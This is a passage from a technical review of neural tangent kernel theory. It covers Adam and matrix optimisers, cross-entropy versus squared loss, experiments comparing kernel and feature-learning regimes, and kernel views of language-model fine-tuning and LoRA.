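Up to constants, 1 − β₂ can be at most (1 − β₁)/(ρ_b log(ρ_b/((1 − β₁)λ₀δ))), and η̄ must be about the same size as 1 − β₂. For N = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a batch of 32 gives ρ_b ≈ 31 and allows 1 − β₂ of about 0.0002. The default is 0.001. The guaranteed rate η̄λ₀ is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the loss falls by a factor of e roughly every five million steps. (These figures leave out the unknown constants.)

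The guarantee bounds the expected loss on a high-probability event, and the required ε̄ and width also grow with 1/δ. Adam's parameters do not need to decay during training because the gradient noise vanishes along with the loss.

#### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network is trained to solve a differential equation. Its loss is the squared error in the equation at chosen interior points plus the squared error in the prescribed boundary values. Gao treats the Poisson equation, Δu = f, in d dimensions. The loss contains second derivatives of the network with respect to its inputs, which makes all the conditions stricter. Ignoring logarithms, the width must be at least d²/λ₀ + d⁴/λ₀², ε̄ must be of order d², and η̄ can be at most (1 − β₁)/d².

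The guaranteed rate for full-batch Adam is (1 − β₁)λ₀/d² per step, compared with λ₀/d² for gradient descent. At β₁ = 0.9, Adam's guaranteed rate is therefore ten times slower. Gao acknowledges that the theory shows no advantage over SGD, although Adam often trains faster in practice. Zero loss at the chosen points also does not imply that the network solves the equation elsewhere.

### Is there an equivalent for cross-entropy?

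No theorem of this kind seems to have been published for Adam with cross-entropy, though such proofs have existed for gradient descent for years. *A Dynamical View on Optimization Algorithms of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that one earlier analysis covered both losses across many architectures, with exponential decay for squared loss and polynomial decay for cross-entropy. Yang and Littwin's theorem does cover Adam with cross-entropy for a fixed number of steps.

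Gao's proof requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the loss and the total distance travelled to be finite. One-hot cross-entropy satisfies neither condition, so the proof does not carry over directly. In any case, no result with a fixed kernel can hold for all training time at finite width. The last steps in the divergence proof of Yu and colleagues show that unbounded logits force an unbounded kernel, however the weights reached their values. Any optimiser that drives the logistic loss to zero in their networks, including Adam, must therefore change the kernel.

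A guarantee up to a target loss looks more feasible. With damping as strong as Gao's, Adam stays within a factor of 2 of momentum gradient descent, and the bounded error signal of cross-entropy helps to keep it there. The margin argument of Ji and Telgarsky, or the separability assumption of Nitanda and colleagues, could then replace the condition λ₀ > 0. Nobody seems to have done this.

When ε is small, we can roughly estimate how long the kernel might stay fixed. In the NTK scaling for Adam, each of the n² hidden weights moves by about η/n per step, so the parameter vector moves by about η per step. The kernel changes by at most order 1/√n per unit of distance, so it changes by at most order ηT/√n after T steps. This bound is useful for about √n/η steps, or 10,000 steps at a width of 10,000 with η = 0.01. Under gradient descent on one-hot cross-entropy, the distance grows only like log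 T, so the same bound stays useful for a number of steps exponential in √n.

For both optimisers, however, the bound fails when the logits are of order √n. Adam reaches that point sooner because its logits grow roughly like ηT, while those of gradient descent grow roughly like log T. Until then, Adam follows the linearised model, which on separable data tends towards the largest ℓ∞ margin if ε is negligible and the learning rate decays slowly enough.

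### Optimisers that act on whole matrices

Some newer optimisers are not entrywise. Muon, which several developers of large language models use, replaces a layer's momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by inverse fourth roots of matrices that accumulate past gradients. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted distribution changes along each direction in parameter space. K-FAC approximates that inverse layer by layer. In all four, the update of one weight depends on the gradients of others, so Yang and Littwin's theorem does not apply.

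#### Scaling rules

For most of these optimisers, existing work provides only a rule for scaling the step size with width so that the network learns features. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, credits Ishikawa and Karakida (2024) with such rules for K-FAC and Shampoo. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026), in *Extending μP*, derive rules for six optimisers from a condition on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The condition is that, for a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, both the weight matrix and its update should have a spectral norm of order √(n_out/n_in).

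In a square hidden layer, the norm should therefore be of order 1. An Adam update on one example has entries of about ±1 in a rank-one pattern, and its spectral norm is n, so the step size must be of order 1/n. A Muon update has spectral norm 1 by construction and needs no scaling. The rules for a network of width n are:

| Optimiser | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
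| AdamW, ADOPT, Sophia | 1 | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ |
| LAMB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo | n^(1/2) | 1 | n^(−1/2) |
| Muon | not used | 1 | not used |

ADOPT is a variant of Adam, Sophia divides by an estimate of the curvature, and LAMB rescales each layer's update by the size of its weights. Gupta and colleagues trained small language models at several widths and found that the best learning rate for one width also worked for the others.

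*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to residual networks that grow in both width and depth, and applies it to Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, Lion and several other optimisers. In a network of L residual blocks, the multiplier on each block can be as large as 1/√L if a block contains one weight matrix. If a block contains two or more, as in a transformer, the multiplier must be of order 1/L, because the updates of the matrices in a block also multiply each other.

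These derivations cover one training step of a linear network on one example, and need further assumptions to extend to nonlinear networks and more steps. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the batch size does not grow with the width. The rules give the size of the updates but no equation for the outputs. Zhao points out that the condition can hold at the start of training but fail later, and proposes a version of Muon that removes from each update the component along the weight matrix's largest singular direction. This keeps the spectral norm of the weights fixed if the steps are small enough.

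#### Kernel limits

No kernel limit for Muon seems to have appeared. *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) takes a different route and bounds the speed of training through the second derivatives of the loss. But the simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose that the features are fixed, each step uses one example, and there is no momentum. The gradient of a layer is then a matrix of rank one, and Muon merely divides it by its norm. If K_l is the contribution of layer l to the NTK, the output at x changes by

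−η sign(χ_b) Σ_l K_l(x, x_b)/√K_l(x_b, x_b).

As with SignSGD, only the sign of the error signal matters, and the resulting matrix is not symmetric. For a batch, UVᵀ depends on all the examples jointly, so the operator is probably nonlinear here too.

Natural gradient descent is simpler. For squared loss, the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ up to a constant, and using its pseudo-inverse in the linearised model gives, if K is invertible,

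f′ = −η(f − y) on the training points.

The kernel no longer appears in the error dynamics, so every error pattern shrinks at the same rate instead of at a rate set by its eigenvalue. The parameters still move only within the span of the training gradients, so the final predictions are still those of kernel regression. Gao cites a kernel-based convergence proof for natural gradient descent on physics-informed networks, and Karakida and Osawa showed in 2020 that, under certain conditions, K-FAC has the same fast infinite-width dynamics.

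The logistic loss leads to a different classifier. The Fisher matrix now contains the factor p(1 − p) for each example, where p is the probability of the correct class, and the error signal has size 1 − p. Dividing one by the other gives

yᵢfᵢ′ = η/pᵢ.

Once the model is confident, every training logit grows at the same constant rate η, and the loss falls exponentially. All the margins become equal in the limit, so the classifier tends to K(x, X)K⁻¹y, the solution of kernel regression on the labels ±1. Gradient descent on the same loss converges to the max-margin classifier. In practice, practitioners add a damping constant to the Fisher matrix. Once p(1 − p) is small enough, the constant dominates and the updates become those of ordinary gradient descent.

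## Experiments on networks trained from scratch

The proofs require such large widths that they don't establish whether a particular trained network behaves like its infinite-width limit. Researchers have therefore trained networks alongside their kernel or linearised counterparts and compared the two. Below, n is the width.

### Linearised networks with momentum and cross-entropy

Lee and colleagues trained each network and its linearised model on the same data with the same kind of optimiser.

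| Network | Width | Data | Loss | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers, ReLU | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared | Gradient descent, η = 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers, tanh | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared | Full-batch momentum, η = 0.1 |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images | Squared | SGD with momentum, batch 8, η = 1 |
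| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers, ReLU | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST digits, ten classes | Cross-entropy | SGD with momentum, batch 64, η = 1 |

In all four cases, the plotted outputs and loss curves of the two models agreed closely. The learning rates are for the NTK parametrisation. Dividing by the width gives the equivalent rate in the standard parametrisation, so a rate of 1 at width 2,048 corresponds to about 0.0005. Lee and colleagues chose rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, so these runs do not test the large steps that people use when they tune for accuracy.

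Under cross-entropy, some logits kept growing late in training, which greatly widened the gap between the two models if they had already drifted apart before this steady growth began. In a tanh network of depth 4 on two-class CIFAR-10 data, the drift started later at larger widths, as the theory for limited training time predicts. With squared loss, the final gap shrank with width and grew as the training set went from 32 to 4,096 examples. A width that is enough for a few hundred images may therefore be too small for a full dataset.

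The network's own kernel at initialisation predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. At width n, the random initial kernel differs from its limit by order 1/√n, while training changed it by only about 1/n. A network can therefore be nearly linear in its parameters and still differ appreciably from its infinite-width limit.

Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the kernel regime. Later comparisons support this less well for convolutional networks. The review *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that infinite-width kernels often outperform finite networks but usually do worse than conventional convolutional ones. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes results from Fort and colleagues (2020), who found that the kernel changes quickly during the first few epochs and much more slowly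 afterwards. They also found that switching to linearised training after a period of ordinary training worked about as well as ordinary training with a small learning rate. The linear approximation can therefore work well late in training, but around a kernel that early training has already changed.

### Kernel and mean-field limits for a small classifier

A finite network has more than one possible infinite-width limit. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (Golikov, 2020) compares how well several of these limits approximate the same reference network, which has one hidden layer of 128 leaky ReLU units. Golikov trained this network on 1,000 images from the first two classes of CIFAR-10, using binary cross-entropy and 50 epochs of full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02. He then widened the network under different scaling rules and measured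 the test loss on 2,000 images, averaging over five random seeds.

The output of a one-hidden-layer network splits into four sums. One contains the initial weights of both layers, two combine the change in one layer with the initial weights of the other, and the last contains the product of the two changes. Under the NTK scaling, the product shrinks like 1/n as the width n grows, and the other three sums remain. Under the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over units and each unit learns features, all four remain.

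The mean-field limit followed the reference network's test loss more closely than the NTK limit. The NTK limit was more accurate at small enough learning rates, because the product of the two changes falls faster with the learning rate than either change. The mean-field limit also starts from an output of exactly zero, unlike the reference network, and this error matters more when training changes the network less. When Golikov kept the learning rate of the standard parametrisation fixed while widening the network, the test loss diverged.

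With three or more hidden layers, Golikov's mean-field scaling gave a limit that outputs zero and that gradient descent cannot train. RMSProp, with a learning rate of 0.0002 in the experiments, trained it because it normalises the gradients. The problem comes from initial weights of order 1/n in every layer above the first. A hidden unit then sums n random terms of order 1/n, and the sum vanishes like 1/√n. The later μP, which has largely overtaken this result, keeps hidden weights at order 1/√n and makes only the output weights smaller, so gradient descent has a feature-learning limit at any depth.

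### Hinge loss, which stops by itself

For a label y = ±1 and network output f, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf). It is zero once the margin yf reaches 1, so a network that can fit its data finishes training in finite time. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the experimenter has to choose when to stop, and that choice affects how far the kernel moves. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019) uses hinge losses for this reason and reports that they give results very similar to cross-entropy.

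Their fully connected networks had five hidden layers and classified MNIST digits as odd or even from the first ten principal components of each image. They trained on 10,000 examples with a squared hinge loss and full batches, for at most two million steps. As the width n grew, differences between networks with different random initialisations shrank like 1/√n, and the gap between the test error and its plateau of about 5.4% shrank roughly like 1/n. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks made the error almost independent of width, as long as the networks could fit the data. Most of the benefit of extra width in this experiment therefore came from reducing the effect of the random initialisation.

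In convolutional networks trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10, single networks with 40 to 64 channels reached 67% to 72% accuracy, and the best very wide ones reached about 77.5%. An average of 20 networks with 64 channels reached 80.7%. Averages of networks near that width did better than averages of much wider ones, and Geiger and colleagues suggested that changes in the kernel during training might explain this.

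#### Moving between the two regimes

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied the training regime directly with the output scaling of Chizat and colleagues. They trained α(f − f₀), where f₀ is the network's initial output, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. Their main experiments trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images sorted into two groups of classes, using a smoothed hinge loss and discretised gradient flow.

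The change in the kernel during training and the test error both depended on the product α√n. When α√n was large, the relative change in the kernel was about 1/(α√n), and when it was near 1, the kernel changed by about its own size. The test error matched that of a kernel frozen at initialisation once α√n reached about 1,000. An unscaled network has α = 1, so it would need around a million units per layer to reach that value.

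There is a simple argument for this boundary. The input of each hidden unit changes at a speed of about 1/(α√n), while the kernel method fits the data in a time of order 1. If α√n is much larger than 1, training therefore ends before the hidden units have moved much. If it is much smaller, the units change by order 1 while the scaled output is still only about α√n, so the weights have to keep growing. With L hidden layers and all weights growing by a factor λ, the output grows like λ^(L+1), so that λ ends near (α√n)^(−1/(L+1)). The kernel grows like λ^(2L), which gives

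change in kernel ∼ (α√n)^(−2L/(L+1)).

For L = 3, the predicted exponent is −1.5, and the measured exponent was about −1.3. This argument relies on the hinge loss having a finite stopping time. Under cross-entropy, the weights keep moving slowly, so the boundary between the regimes should also depend on the training time.

Which regime generalised better depended on the architecture and the data. All the tasks in the table had two classes and 10,000 training examples.

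| Network | Data | Training | Lower test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST, EMNIST letters, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Gradient flow | Kernel regime |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam, batch 32 | Kernel regime |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | First 10 principal components of MNIST | Gradient flow | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam, batch 32 | Feature learning |
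| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Adam, batch 32 | Unclear |

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Adam were in the kernel regime for one architecture and learned features for the other, so the optimiser alone did not determine the regime. Kernel learning with a trained network's final kernel gave essentially the same test error as the network itself.

Later studies gave more support to feature learning. Paccolat and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on MNIST with varying amounts of data, and the test error fell like p^(−1/3) in the kernel regime and p^(−1/2) with feature learning, where p is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data in the kernel regime, but four times as much with feature learning. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) examined the effect of small-batch noise,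 again with a hinge loss. With 1,024 training images, feature learning with a suitably tuned noise level gave the lowest test error on image datasets. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the kernel regime did best at the highest noise level. The better regime under gradient flow can therefore differ from the better regime when the noise is also tuned.

### ADAM* and the performance gap of kernels

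Kernel models may do worse than ordinary networks because they cannot learn features, or because they are usually built to match training with SGD while practitioners use Adam. Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that the optimiser explains at least part of the gap.

Sernau freezes every layer except the last one. If g_ω(x) is a frozen feature with random parameters ω, the kernel is

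Θ(x, x′) = E[g_ω(x) g_ω(x′)],

where the expectation is over ω. Sernau calls this the NTK because features do not change in the kernel limit, but it is only the part of the NTK that comes from the output weights. The hidden weights contribute a second term of similar size.

Adam stores an average squared gradient for every weight, and an infinitely wide layer has infinitely many weights. ADAM* replaces each squared gradient with its expectation over ω, which for a finite layer is the average across the width. All the weights that feed one output then share a single divisor. Write χᵢ for the error signal at step i. With one example per step, the gradient of an output weight is g_ω(xᵢ)χᵢ/√n, so its expected square is Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)χᵢ²/n and can be computed from the kernel. Starting from zero output weights, the model after t steps is

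f(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) χᵢ cᵢ, with the sum over steps i = 1, …, t,

cᵢ = Σⱼ β₁^(j−i) · (1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ʲ) · (v̂ⱼ/(1 − β₂ʲ))^(−1/2), with j from i to t,

v̂ⱼ = β₂v̂ⱼ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) Θ(xⱼ, xⱼ) χⱼ².

The coefficient cᵢ includes all the effects of momentum and the changing divisor on example i's contribution. The model is still a combination of kernel functions.

ADAM* differs from the infinite-width limit of Adam, which the neural tangent operator describes. Its shared divisor changes the size of the step for each output but keeps the step's direction in feature space, whereas Adam changes both. The two methods differ even on the first step on a single example. Up to a constant factor, ADAM* follows the ordinary kernel on that step, as SGD does, whereas Adam with negligible ε follows the sign kernel.

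#### The language-model test

Sernau trained a six-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and an embedding dimension of 512 for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Only the transformer's MLP blocks varied between runs:

- an ordinary MLP;
- an MLP of the same size with its first weight matrix frozen;
- a finite kernel model of the same width with SGD-style updates;
- the same kernel model with ADAM* updates.

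The SGD-style kernel had a higher final loss than the frozen MLP at the same width, although neither learned features inside the block. The ADAM* kernel closely tracked the frozen MLP over a wide range of widths. Sernau shows this in a plot but does not quantify the gap.

ADAM* therefore closed the gap to an MLP with frozen features, but the experiment did not show that it closes the gap to an ordinary MLP. Sernau expects it to do so at infinite width but leaves this to future work, so the abstract's claim that ADAM* models "erase this performance gap" goes beyond what was tested. The attention layers could also still learn features. A finite kernel model with frozen features is equivalent to a frozen MLP whose last layer trains with the corresponding optimiser, so Sernau in effect compared optimisers on one linear layer and found that a shared adaptive step size recovers most of Adam's benefit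 there. This fits with *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026), in which a 50-million-parameter transformer ended with about 8% higher loss under SGD than under Adam.

Sernau also proves that an infinite set of frozen features can reproduce anything feature learning would do. Every possible feature is already present, so moving the distribution of ω a little is equivalent to reweighting the output weights. The result covers which functions the model can represent, but does not show that gradient descent finds the same function from the same amount of data. On the XOR problem, for instance, kernel methods need many more examples than a network whose weights move far.

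### Squared loss as a substitute

One way to avoid the difficulties of cross-entropy is to train classifiers on squared loss, for which kernel theory is much more complete. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) supports this approach with theory and experiments. Its theorems concern networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime. The experiments used standard residual networks, with five runs per setting. The researchers encoded the K classes as K maximally separated points on a sphere (simplex coding), because one-hot targets work poorly with squared loss when there are many classes.

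The table lists the figure for cross-entropy first and the figure for squared loss second. PGD and AutoAttack are methods for finding small changes to an image that make the classifier fail. The table gives the accuracy under these attacks when each pixel value may change by at most 2/255.

| Network and data | Accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.15 / 95.04 | 8.81 / 30.53 | 2.74 / 4.10 |
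| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.94 / 95.02 | 1.04 / 37.47 | 0.33 / 5.37 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.82 / 78.91 | 2.31 / 13.76 | 0.99 / 3.67 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.89 / 79.65 | 0.83 / 6.48 | 0.42 / 2.73 |

The two losses give similar accuracies, and neither is better in every case. Hu and colleagues also cite large-scale experiments by Hui and Belkin (2020), in which squared loss tended to do better on language tasks and cross-entropy slightly better on images.

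The PGD figures exaggerate the gain in robustness. The wide network classified 37% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD but only 5% under the stronger AutoAttack, so most of the apparent advantage came from the weakness of the attack. Hu and colleagues point out that attacks on squared-loss classifiers are hard to construct. The advantage was more solid for networks trained on attacked images. Against AutoAttack at a strength of 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 40.5% instead of 37.1% when training used three attack steps, and 44.8% instead of 41.9% when it used seven.

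Squared loss also improved calibration, which Hu and colleagues measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The error fell from 0.028 to 0.0097 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.094 to 0.068 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They argue that the best output under squared loss is a linear function of the true probability, whereas under cross-entropy it is the log-odds, which a network with bounded outputs cannot represent when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the logit is at most 3, for example, the probability cannot exceed 0.953. Models trained with cross-entropy can still be well calibrated, since Wu and colleagues proved that logistic regression with a suitable stopping time is calibrated in the limit of many examples. A drawback of squared loss is that its estimated probabilities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

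These results support using squared loss as a training method. They are weaker evidence that kernel theory for squared loss describes classifiers trained on cross-entropy. Two networks with 95% accuracy can make different errors. The two losses also differ in properties that matter for the theory, such as whether the logits converge, which step sizes are stable and whether the kernel can stay fixed indefinitely. Hu and colleagues expected their conclusions to extend beyond the kernel regime, but similar accuracy in residual networks does not show that those networks were in the kernel regime.

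### Recent measurements of the kernel

Recent measurements cover only some of the combinations that matter in practice. Yu et al. and Plenk et al. measured kernel change under cross-entropy, but on small problems or a few selected inputs. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) measured how far the kernel of a convolutional network had rotated from its initial direction. It used a more practical stopping rule, ending training at a mean squared error of 0.1 or at an iteration limit.

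The kernel generally rotated more during training when the ratio of depth to width was higher. It rotated substantially even at a small initial weight variance, where different random initialisations gave very similar kernels. Deep networks with this small variance are hard to train, so the extra steps they need may account for some of the rotation. At a larger initial variance, the kernels of networks with the same depth-to-width ratio rotated by more similar amounts, which suggests that width alone is the wrong measure of how close a deep network is to the kernel regime.

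*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and an L2 penalty. It measured the distance between the trained networks and the NTK predictor at widths from 4 to 4,096, with and without a simplified attention step before the network. The title's claim about "any practical width" goes beyond these measurements and relies on a theoretical width requirement that grows with the sixth power of a condition number of the data. Some of the measured distance may come from the optimiser, because the infinite-width limit under Adam is not generally the NTK predictor.

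Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement that varies the loss, the optimiser and the width together and stops training when practitioners would.

### Inferring a limit from finite widths

A single finite network does not determine which infinite-width limit is the right one for it. Golikov extended one reference network to larger widths in several ways, each with a different limit. At width 128, the limit that best approximated the network depended on the learning rate. Geiger and colleagues could put a network of any width in either regime by changing α. Reports that wider networks behave more like kernels therefore mean little unless they include the rule for scaling the step size and the initial weights.

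Training networks at many widths gives a rough estimate of the rate of convergence. In their study of random initialisation, Geiger and colleagues predicted that the test error of single networks would exceed that of an average of networks by an amount proportional to 1/n. When they fitted the exponent to their data, they found about −0.84 instead of −1. They state this scaling in terms of the number of parameters, which grows like n². They attribute such differences to corrections that are still visible at the widths they could train.

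With cross-entropy, training time also matters, because the kernel's drift depends jointly on width and time. Measuring how the two interact would require a grid of widths and training times, with the same parametrisation throughout. An experiment with Adam would also need the neural tangent operator as its baseline, since the distance from the NTK predictor would combine the effects of finite width and the optimiser.

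## Evidence from fine-tuning and large-model training

Yang and Littwin proved that, in the NTK parametrisation, Adam with cross-entropy has an infinite-width limit with fixed features for a fixed number of training steps. Their theorem does not give a width at which a real model follows this limit, so it does not establish whether any real language model trains close to it.

Fine-tuning is the most promising place to look for kernel behaviour. A network that has already learned from a large body of text trains briefly on a small labelled dataset, and the relevant kernel is the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights. This kernel contains the features learned in pretraining, unlike the infinite-width kernel of a random network.

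### Kernel behaviour from a pretrained start

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that training shows kernel behaviour if two approximations hold for every input x and every step t:

- Linearisation: f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁).
- Fixed features: ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ are the pretrained weights.

The linearisation assumption limits the size of each step, and the fixed-features assumption limits how much the gradients change over the whole run. If both hold, a fixed kernel describes the outputs under SGD.

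Malladi and colleagues use the sign kernel, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), for Adam. Early in training with a small learning rate, the parameters hardly move over the steps that Adam's running averages cover, so the averaged gradients all come from nearly the same point and the update is close to a sign update.

This argument also assumes that the gradient varies little between batches. If the noise in a gradient entry is three times its mean, that entry's update is only about 0.32 times as large as a sign update. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning with pure sign updates gave about the same accuracy as Adam. The sign kernel is also approximate for their runs, because it is exact only for one example per step and they used batches of 2, 4 or 8.

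### Why the prompt matters

Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the pretrained network. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead turns the task into the fill-in-the-blank problem that the network was pretrained on. To classify a film review, for example, one appends "It was" and a blank, and compares the network's logits for "great" and "terrible".

The theory of Malladi and colleagues relies on this difference. They call a task natural if the pretrained network's error signal on every example, before any fine-tuning, goes to zero as the network gets wider. If the task is natural, and the network's outputs neither blow up with width nor stay frozen, both approximations hold in the limit. For SGD, this is because the steps are proportional to the error signal, so the weights barely have to change when the network almost solves the task already. A new output layer has not been trained on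 the task, so the condition fails.

In the experiments, prompts brought the kernel's accuracy closer to that of fine-tuning. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with SGD and 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 89.2% and fine-tuning 89.7%. Without a prompt, the kernel reached 77.7% and fine-tuning 85.6%. But the theorem gives a plausible mechanism more than a description of the actual network, whose width was 768. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the pretrained network was only 51.2% accurate, about the same as guessing.

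### The 14 tasks

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 text-classification tasks. They drew five random training sets per task, with 16 or 64 examples per class. The table gives results with 64 examples per class, measured by F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) for MRPC and QQP and by accuracy in percent for the other tasks. The symmetric kernel, which applies the sign to both gradients, has no theoretical justification as a description of Adam, but standard methods can fit it.

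| Task | Adam fine-tuning | Sign kernel | Symmetric sign kernel | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.1 | Yes |
| SST-5, sentiment in five grades | 48.5 | 43.6 | 49.1 | Yes |
| MR, film reviews | 86.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 | Yes |
| CR, product reviews | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.4 | Yes |
| RTE, entailment | 67.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | Yes |
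| MRPC, paraphrase | 80.9 | 77.3 | 77.4 | Yes |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 69.8 | 66.1 | 63.7 | Yes |
| AG News, topic | 86.8 | 86.2 | 85.9 | Not with Adam |
| MPQA, opinion | 84.6 | 81.8 | 79.0 | No |
| TREC, question type | 92.6 | 21.0 | 82.0 | No |
| QNLI, question answering | 74.2 | 66.5 | 65.4 | No |
| MNLI, entailment | 67.9 | 58.5 | 60.8 | No |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.9 | 66.8 | 64.1 | No |

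High kernel accuracy does not show that fine-tuning follows the kernel. For the symmetric kernel, Malladi and colleagues fitted the coefficients with a regularised logistic loss and chose the penalty on validation data. The result shows what the gradient features can do, whatever path Adam takes. They therefore also measured the two approximations directly. A task passed if

- the kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy;
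- the linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning;
- the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2.

They chose these thresholds by hand, and the last one is lenient, since a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass. The linearisation test separates the tasks better. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 79.0% before training to 88.6% for the linearised model and 89.3% for the network. On SNLI, it rose from 49.8% to 56.9% for the linearised model and 76.9% for the network, so the linearised model achieved about a quarter of the network's gain.

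Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt is little more than a colon. The MNLI and SNLI prompts join two sentences with "Maybe", which is often ungrammatical. Many MPQA examples are only one or two words long, but the prompt is designed to follow a complete sentence. AG News instead failed because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the network to stay linear, even though the kernel solves the task. This suggests that tuning for accuracy can by itself push a run out of the kernel regime.

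The kernel fell further behind with more data. With 512 examples per class and SGD, the gap grew from 3.6 to 8.5 points on MRPC and from 8.3 to 11 on MNLI. The evidence covers only one fairly small model and short classification runs. *MLP Fusion* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compresses language models while preserving the sign kernel, but it assumes that the kernel description holds and does not test it.

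### LoRA as a random projection

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains only a correction BA, where B has k columns and A has k rows. With k = 8 and matrices of size 768 × 768, this leaves about 12,000 trainable parameters per matrix instead of 590,000. B starts as a random Gaussian matrix and A starts at zero, so the network's outputs are initially unchanged.

Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG(x), and the gradient with respect to B is zero because A is zero. The LoRA kernel is therefore a sum over layers of the inner products of BᵀG(x) and BᵀG(x′). A random projection approximately preserves inner products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so for large enough k this kernel is close to the kernel of full fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues conclude that if full fine-tuning with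 SGD shows kernel behaviour, so does LoRA with SGD, with nearly the same kernel.

The approximation is rough for one matrix at k = 8, where the relative error can be about √(2/k), or 50%. If 24 matrices contribute equally and independently, the relative error falls to about 10%.

The theorem covers SGD, and the argument does not carry over to sign updates, because a random projection mixes the entries whose signs matter. Write gⱼ and g′ⱼ for the columns of G(x) and G(x′). On average over B, the sign kernel of LoRA is proportional to

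Σⱼ gⱼ · g′ⱼ / ‖g′ⱼ‖,

which is the ordinary kernel with each column rescaled. Take a single column with g′ = (3, 1) and g = (1, −2). Full fine-tuning with sign updates gives a kernel value of 1 − 2 = −1, while LoRA gives (3 − 2)/√10 ≈ 0.32. A step on x′ then moves the output at x in opposite directions under the two methods. Similar accuracy from LoRA and full fine-tuning under Adam would therefore need a different explanation.

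The account also assumes that B stays near its random start. *LoRA-One* (2025) proves for a linear model that LoRA's factors instead align with the gradient at the first step of full fine-tuning, and uses this to design a better initialisation. Aligned factors are learned features, which LoRA could not have if B were a fixed random projection.

### LoRA with cross-entropy

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, make the weaker assumption that the network is linear in the weight change δ = BA. They keep the product BA, so the model is quadratic in the trained factors A and B. A can then learn, and training is no longer a kernel method in A and B.

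Their results hold for any convex, nonnegative and twice-differentiable loss, including cross-entropy. With N examples and K outputs:

- full fine-tuning has a best solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN;
- if LoRA's rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > KN, then after a tiny random perturbation of the loss, every point where gradient descent can settle is a global minimum.

With 32 examples and two classes, KN is 64 and a rank of 11 satisfies the condition. The common rank of 8 satisfies it for at most 17 examples, while 50,000 examples require a rank of 447. The condition is sufficient, and there is no evidence that LoRA fails at lower ranks.

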